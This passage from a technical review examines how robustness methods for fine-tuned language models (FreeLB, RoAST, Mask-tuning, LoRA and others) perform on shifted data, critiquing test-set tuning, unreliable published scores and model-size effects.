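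There was no stable trend across models, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. Using straight lines instead of flexible curves made little difference.

The raw scores also depend on the choice of test. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model did well on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS, so a result from either test alone would look conclusive but be incomplete. The spread over three runs was about 4 points on both tests, but some other results were too unstable to interpret. For example, OLMo2 with 32 billion weights, trained on MNLI, averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of 24.8 points. OPT's OOD scores also rose and fell sharply during training, so the choice of checkpoint alone could change a conclusion.

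The experiment compares checkpoints of the same model rather than different methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compare methods directly and find that the best ones on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the user's problem. For a user with a known shift, those results are more useful than an average over unrelated tests.

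### Choosing settings on the test data

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) measured how much it matters how a method's settings are chosen. They compared vanilla training with eight other methods on seven image datasets, each divided into several domains, training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. One dataset consists of handwritten digits whose colour is an unreliable shortcut to the label.

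The table shows OOD accuracy on these digits for vanilla training and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for learning features that let the same classifier work in every training domain.

| How they chose the settings | Vanilla | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Validation data from the test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 |

IRM has no advantage over the baseline when settings are chosen on the training domains. It scores 11.7 points higher if both methods' settings are chosen using the test domain, and the gain would be 18 points if only IRM had that access. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the access by trying 20 combinations of settings for each method and not using the test domain to decide when to stop training.

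No method beat vanilla training by more than one point on average across the seven datasets, under any of the three selection rules. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so that a lucky search would not be mistaken for a better method.

Choosing settings by their test scores can produce an apparent gain even when the settings make no difference. The best of 20 equally good runs scores on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. With the standard deviation of 1.3 points estimated for HANS, that adds 2.4 points, equal to most of HiddenCut's gain there.

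*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a set of questions about images in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. The dataset has no official validation set, and almost all published methods used the OOD test set to choose their models.

Testing on several domains reduces leakage from the test data, because settings are less likely to suit every domain by chance. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures the possible leakage as the difference in test accuracy between settings chosen on the test domain and settings chosen on ID data. This difference shrank as the number of test domains grew.

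In the HiddenCut paper, Chen and colleagues searched five values for the length of the removed span and four for the share of candidate tokens. The best development scores in those searches match the ones in their main GLUE comparison, so the in-distribution gains may be slightly inflated, because the vanilla model didn't have these extra settings to tune. Nothing in the paper suggests that they tuned on the challenge sets.

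Choosing settings on ID data avoids leakage, but ID scores may not predict performance on shifted data. Zhou and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between scores on the standard inference sets during training, but low correlations between those sets and many of the challenge sets. Where ID and shifted performance are negatively related, as in Teney and colleagues' examples, ID selection discards the models that do best on shifted data. A reasonable compromise is to choose settings on one shifted dataset and report results on others that have a different source or shortcut.

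### A reporting standard

A paper that claims a gain on shifted data should meet these conditions:

1. **Runs:** Train each method with at least five seeds, and more if the claimed gain is smaller than the spread. Report the mean and standard deviation, not the best run.
2. **Items:** Publish every model's prediction for every item, so that others can run a paired test. For items from templates, treat the template as the unit.
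3. **ID accuracy:** Print the ID score beside each OOD score. Fit the baseline to vanilla models of several sizes and training lengths, and report both effective and relative robustness.
4. **Tests:** Use several shifted datasets that include both changes of domain and challenge sets. Report each one separately, with the score for a constant answer and the accuracy for each label.
5. **Tuning:** Give the baseline the same number of trials as the new method. State which data decided the settings and the checkpoint, and keep the final test sets out of both decisions.

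## How the methods compare on the same tests

Most papers that introduce a robustness method use their own tests, so the methods' gains are hard to compare. A few later papers compare several methods on the same shifted data. The gains are mostly small, and changing the pre-trained model usually has a larger effect than changing the method.

### Five methods on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues tested five methods on their BOSS benchmark in 2023. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-base to recognise names in text and T5-base for the other four tasks. Two of the methods were EDA, which makes random edits to the training text, and FreeLB, which perturbs the embeddings. The other three change what the model is trained to predict or how much each example counts:

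- **Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss and one with $p=0.1$ keeps 81%. Hard examples, which may include exceptions to a shortcut, therefore count for more.
- **Label smoothing** trains the model towards a less certain target, such as 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for the other, instead of 1 and 0.
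- **A bias ensemble** trains the main model together with a weaker one that captures known shortcuts, so the main model gains less from learning them too. Only the main model makes predictions at test time.

The table shows accuracy on the shifted datasets, or a related score called F1 for the last two tasks.

| Task | Shifted data | Vanilla | FreeLB | Focal loss | Label smoothing | EDA | Bias ensemble |
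|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | DynaSent | 47.4 | 47.9 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| | SemEval | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| | SST | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 63.4 |
| Toxic comments | AdvCivil | 57.5 | 63.6 | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | 47.0 |
| | Implicit Hate | 63.8 | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.7 | – | 61.1 |
| | ToxiGen | 68.8 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 68.0 | – | 65.3 |
| Inference | ANLI | 36.2 | 36.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 34.5 | 35.2 |
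| | ContractNLI | 37.1 | 40.9 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 46.3 | 17.8 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 46.4 | – |
| Names | CoNLL | 69.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 68.8 | – | – |
| | E-NER | 48.0 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 48.0 | – | – |
| | WNUT | 45.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 47.2 | – | – |
| Question answering | AdvQA | 51.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 50.9 | – | – |
| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 39.6 | 36.0 | 34.5 | – | – |
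| **Average change** | | | **+0.9** | **−0.4** | **−0.2** | **−1.9** | **−6.2** |

FreeLB did best, scoring higher than vanilla fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 datasets. The changes ranged from +6.1 points on AdvCivil to −2.4 on CoNLL. Its average score on the five in-distribution test sets changed by less than 0.1 points, so better in-distribution accuracy does not explain the average gain. But a method with no effect would score higher on at least 9 of 15 datasets by chance about 30% of the time, and the average gain is only 1.5 times its standard error across the datasets.

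Almost half of FreeLB's total gain comes from AdvCivil, and without that dataset its average gain is 0.5 points. Models that were worse at recognising toxicity in the training domain tended to do better on AdvCivil. FreeLB lowered accuracy in the training domain by 1.5 points, so its gain on AdvCivil may reflect this trend rather than any special robustness.

The baseline score is also uncertain. Vanilla fine-tuning scores 57.5% on AdvCivil in Yuan and colleagues' comparison of the five methods, but 50.7% in their comparison with larger models. This 6.8-point difference is larger than any of FreeLB's gains. Using the toxicity scores from the comparison with larger models would raise FreeLB's average gain from 0.9 points to 1.7. Yuan and colleagues do not report the number of runs or any measure of spread for the five methods, so readers cannot tell how much of these differences is ordinary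 variation.

The EDA results have more serious problems. EDA's published toxicity scores are identical to the vanilla scores, so the table leaves them out. On the inference task, EDA lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 65.6% on MNLI, the training distribution, and from 63.3% to 46.4% on WANLI. Gokhale and colleagues found a drop of only 2.4 points on SNLI, so a failed run or a coding mistake seems a more likely cause of these large drops than EDA's edits. EDA's 9-point gain on ContractNLI is also doubtful. Two other models scored 46.29% there without fine-tuning on inference data, which suggests this is roughly the score for always giving the most common label.

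The bias ensemble's WANLI score is missing here because the published figure, 17.79%, is another error. It is identical to the ContractNLI figure, and it is impossible on a 5,000-item test, where every score is a multiple of 0.02. The method also cut in-distribution accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.9% to 50.7%, so this version clearly trained badly.

The vanilla scores match those that captions elsewhere in the paper attribute to T5-large and DeBERTa-large. These captions are probably wrong, because the accompanying text names the base models for two of the tasks. If they were right, the baseline would have had the advantage of a larger model.

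Yuan and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2023 version of their paper that the five methods offer no significant improvement over vanilla fine-tuning. The evidence on FreeLB is consistent with no benefit or a small one. The results for EDA and the bias ensemble are too unreliable to show how well a sound implementation of either would perform.

### Thirteen methods with three seeds

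In *RoAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) made a statistically stronger comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and MNLI using vanilla fine-tuning and thirteen other methods, with three seeds for each. They measured average accuracy on five shifted sentiment datasets and seven shifted inference datasets.

They also tested the models on adversarial text. Some of it came from an algorithm that replaced words to fool vanilla BERT and RoBERTa models, and some from people who wrote examples to fool a model. The table shows how many points eight of the methods gained or lost compared with vanilla fine-tuning.

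| Method | Shifted sentiment | Shifted inference | Adversarial sentiment | Adversarial inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vanilla score* | *91.8* | *64.3* | *66.3* | *48.6* |
| R-Drop | 0.0 | −1.6 | +2.7 | +2.6 |
| HiddenCut | −0.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| FreeLB | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| SMART | −0.3 | −1.0 | +3.8 | +3.7 |
| R3F | 0.0 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +1.7 |
| Penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights | +0.4 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +0.4 |
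| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | +0.1 | +0.4 | +6.2 | +0.2 |
| RoAST | +0.6 | −0.4 | +6.3 | +2.7 |

No method raised accuracy on shifted data by more than 0.8 points. Only three of the thirteen methods raised it on both tasks: FreeLB, the distance penalty, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Most of these gains are less than two standard errors, so three seeds are too few to establish them.

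HiddenCut lowers performance on shifted sentiment data by nearly five standard errors, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the drop. This is a reason to doubt that HiddenCut helps with ordinary changes of domain. It does not directly contradict the gains Chen and colleagues reported, because they used the smaller RoBERTa and mostly tested on challenge sets.

All five methods in the table that use a consistency loss (R-Drop, HiddenCut, SMART, R3F and RoAST) scored lower than vanilla fine-tuning on shifted inference data, while the three without one scored higher. This fits Altinisik and colleagues' finding that training on perturbed embeddings with the correct labels helped on Yelp reviews more reliably than a smoothness penalty. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency loss, and simply dropping words during training also lowered accuracy on shifted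 inference data, by 1.1 points.

The gains on adversarial text are much larger, but part of that text consists of examples that vanilla models got wrong, which favours any method that makes different mistakes. A method's rank on adversarial text is also a poor predictor of its rank on shifted data. For example, SMART had one of the largest gains on adversarial text in natural language inference and one of the largest losses on shifted data.

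### How RoAST combines perturbation with selective updates

RoAST is the method that Kim and colleagues propose. It tries to make the model robust to perturbations without losing what it learned in pre-training, and it works in four steps:

1. Take one gradient step to find a perturbation of the embeddings that raises the loss.
2. Compute the loss on the original and the perturbed text, and add a consistency loss between the two predictions.
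3. Rank the model's weights by importance, measured as the sum of their squared gradients over the previous pass through the data.
4. Update a random selection of weights, choosing important ones more often.

If $r$ is a weight's importance on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of updating it is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta(r-\alpha)}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the threshold and $\beta$ sets how sharp it is. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=5$, a weight at 0.9 has a 73% chance of an update and a weight at 0.5 has a 5% chance. The published formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, but the method's description requires it.

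As in dropout, the method can divide each selected update by $p$ to keep the average update unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that leaving out this correction sometimes worked better, so they tuned whether to apply it.

RoAST also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the ability to recognise texts that do not belong to the task. The average calibration error fell from 7.1% to 5.5% for models trained on SST-2 and from 12.6% to 11.0% for models trained on MNLI.

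The main result is an average relative improvement of 18.4% for sentiment and 7.6% for inference. The relative improvement on each measure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes. On shifted sentiment data, the score rises from 91.79% to 92.38%, which closes 7% of the gap and is the smallest improvement among the five measures. On shifted inference data, the score falls, so these averages mostly reflect other kinds of robustness.

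Another experiment casts doubt on whether ranking weights by importance helps on shifted data. RoAST scored 63.95% on shifted inference data, compared with 64.13% when it chose weights at random and 64.37% when it favoured the least important ones. On shifted sentiment data, it scored only 0.13 points higher with the importance ranking than with random choice.

### Mask-tuning against HiddenCut

*Improving the Reusability of Pre-trained Language Models in Real-world Applications* (Ghanbarzadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains on the five challenge sets used for HiddenCut. Its method, Mask-tuning, hides 5% of the tokens in each example and has the model fill them in. It then trains the model to classify the rewritten text with the original label. The total loss combines the errors from filling the gaps and from classification. All scores below are for RoBERTa-base.

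| Test set | Vanilla | Span Cutoff | HiddenCut | Mask-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | 84.5 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Counterfactual IMDb | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| HANS | 67.8 | 68.4 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| ANLI | 31.2 | 31.1 | 32.8 | 37.4 |
| PAWS | 38.5 | 38.8 | 41.5 | 44.4 |

Mask-tuning gained 5.4 points on average over vanilla fine-tuning, although in-distribution accuracy rose by only about 0.1 points on each training task. It uses the same principle as rule-based augmentation, but the model itself supplies the new words. These words can change a text's meaning while its label stays the same. In a sentence saying that a film handles its story "thinly", the model had changed that word to "tenderly" by the third pass.

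Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues averaged their Mask-tuning scores over five seeds, but they probably copied the vanilla scores from Chen and colleagues. The comparison is less reliable than it looks if the two methods weren't run under the same conditions. The vanilla scores in the two papers are within 0.1 points of each other, even on HANS, where scores vary by several points between seeds.

The Mask-tuning experiments used a masking rate of 5% because it gave the best results on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, so the test sets influenced the settings. The score of 44.4% on PAWS is still far below what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The results make Mask-tuning worth testing further, but they are weaker evidence than 5-point gains would normally be.

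### Staying close to the pre-trained model

If fine-tuning distorts useful features, limiting how far the weights move from their pre-trained values should help. The distance penalty in Kim and colleagues' comparison does this by adding $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta_0$ the pre-trained ones. Mixout also pulls the weights back towards their pre-trained values, but does so through random resets. The distance penalty was one of the few methods that helped on both shifted tasks.

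Linear probing trains the classifier head first, so fine-tuning doesn't start from the random head that Kumar and colleagues blame for the distortion. On their image datasets, this raised OOD accuracy by about 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-large, the gains under shift were only 0.1 and 0.4 points.

Yang and colleagues likewise found only a slight improvement with RoBERTa-base when they trained on MNLI and tested on the shifted inference datasets in GLUE-X. Training the head alone did worse than full fine-tuning on both in-distribution and shifted data, unlike on images. They suggest that language tasks are too complex for frozen features. RoBERTa's pre-training also does little to make the vector passed to the head represent the relation between two sentences.

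Another approach is to combine the models after training, for example by averaging their weights:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_1$$

$\theta_1$ denotes the fine-tuned weights. Averaging them with the pre-trained weights is easiest for generative models, which can attempt a task before fine-tuning. A BERT-type classifier has no trained head before fine-tuning, so only the layers below the head can be averaged.

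*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests combinations of a pre-trained language model and its fine-tuned version. Combining the pre-trained model with one fine-tuned with LoRA raised that model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, from 5.83 to 5.99 out of 10. Accuracy rose negligibly, from 73.71% to 73.87% on commonsense questions and from 65.29% to 65.31% on the exam questions of MMLU. Combining the pre-trained model with one fine-tuned under a distance penalty gave higher accuracy than the LoRA combination on the commonsense questions (74.49%) but lower accuracy on MMLU (63.97%).

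Kim and colleagues used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, so these comparisons don't show how much a lower rate helps. The low rate may also have left less distortion for the distance penalty and linear probing to prevent.

LoRA also limits how the weights can change, but its results on shifted data conflict. In Wang and colleagues' test with GPT2-Medium, LoRA did far better than full fine-tuning on unseen categories. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), it did worse than full fine-tuning at detecting unsafe prompts. With an encoder (the same type of model as BERT), LoRA scored 5.8 points lower on WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and 3.2 points lower on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. With a generative model that had a classifier head, it scored 2.0 and 1.7 points lower.

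With LoRA, both models also flagged a larger share of harmless prompts, by 10.8 points for the encoder and 8.5 for the generative model. These increases could be chance, because the share flagged had a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 points between seeds.

### A better method or a better model?

Changing the pre-trained model produced larger gains on GLUE-X than any of the methods did in the comparisons on BOSS and RoBERTa-large. The table shows the average scores of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models on shifted data. Each large model has about three times as many weights as the base model in its family.

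| Family | Base | Large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 64.1 | 65.8 | +1.7 |
| T5 | 70.1 | 72.8 | +2.8 |
| RoBERTa | 68.7 | 71.6 | +2.9 |
| BART | 65.9 | 70.4 | +4.5 |
| XLNet | 64.6 | 69.7 | +5.1 |
| ELECTRA | 67.8 | 74.6 | +6.8 |

Larger models score an average of 4.0 points higher on shifted data. Their in-distribution scores are 2.9 points higher, and the line fitted to GLUE-X in the previous section predicts that such an increase would come with a gain of about 3.5 points on shifted data. Larger models therefore do better under shift mostly because they are better at the tasks in general, which is still useful to someone choosing a model.

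The choice of model family can matter more than size. ELECTRA-large scored 8.8 points higher than BERT-large with almost the same number of weights. RoBERTa-base, with 125 million weights, scored higher than GPT2-large, with 774 million. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to architecture, but much of the difference may come from pre-training, since RoBERTa-base scored 4.6 points higher than BERT-base with the same basic architecture.

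In BOSS, replacing T5-base with T5-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, raised the average score on the 12 shifted datasets outside name recognition by 2.8 points, while FreeLB raised it by 0.9. The larger model's biggest gains were 9.8 points on ANLI and 7.5 on ContractNLI, but it scored lower than T5-base on three of the datasets.

Kim and colleagues also applied RoAST to six large pre-trained models. They combined their five robustness measures into one score, on which vanilla BERT-large scores 0.

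| Model | Inference: vanilla | Inference: RoAST | Sentiment: vanilla | Sentiment: RoAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 38.0 | 41.3 | 38.4 | 48.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 42.9 | 44.3 | 24.8 | 51.1 |
| XLNet-large | 32.8 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| ELECTRA-large | 39.5 | 43.0 | 47.9 | 49.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 36.2 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 52.2 |

All five newer models scored higher with vanilla fine-tuning than BERT-large did with RoAST. RoAST still improved every model, so a user can combine it with a newer one. But its gains on natural language inference were much smaller for the newer models than for BERT-large. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern with data augmentation.

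### Fine-tuning against in-context learning

Yuan and colleagues got the largest gains under shift on BOSS with a different approach, putting a few labelled examples from the training distribution in the prompts of large generative models. The table averages results over four in-distribution test sets and 12 shifted ones, again leaving out name recognition.

| Model | Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
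| T5-base | vanilla fine-tuning | 90.2 | 54.3 |
| T5-base | FreeLB | 90.1 | 55.2 |
| T5-3B | vanilla fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | examples in the prompt | 70.3 | 43.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | examples in the prompt | 74.7 | 61.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | examples in the prompt | 79.1 | 63.9 |

Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored almost 10 points higher than the fine-tuned T5-base on shifted data but 11 points lower on in-distribution data. About two thirds of its advantage on shifted data came from three datasets: DynaSent, SemEval and SearchQA. The fine-tuned T5-base scored 9 to 10 points higher on WANLI and NewsQA.

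Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 still averaged 60.4 on shifted data and gpt-3.5-turbo 61.2. LLaMA-7B averaged 46.3, higher than its score with examples. The advantage therefore came mostly from the capability of the two OpenAI models rather than from in-context learning. Replacing the examples with ones from the shifted dataset usually did not help, except in question answering.

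Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may also have raised these models' scores. All three models are far weaker than the generative models of 2026, so their scores are a historical comparison and not an estimate of what current models can do.

GPT-3 showed a similar trade-off on the challenge sets. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues cite scores of 75.3% on HANS and 73.7% on PAWS for GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. It scored about the same on HANS as RoBERTa-base with Mask-tuning, and it was the only model in their comparison to beat a constant answer on PAWS. But it scored about 10 points lower than the fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and 8 points lower on QQP.

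The trade-off also appears in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares classifiers for unsafe prompts with an 8-billion-parameter generative model that writes its verdict as text. The best classifier, a fully fine-tuned encoder, scored 7.8 points higher than the generative model on in-distribution data and 2.2 points higher on ToxicChat, but 8.1 points lower on WildJailbreak. The rate at which it flagged harmless prompts in OR-Bench was also 24.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 18.5 to 30.5).
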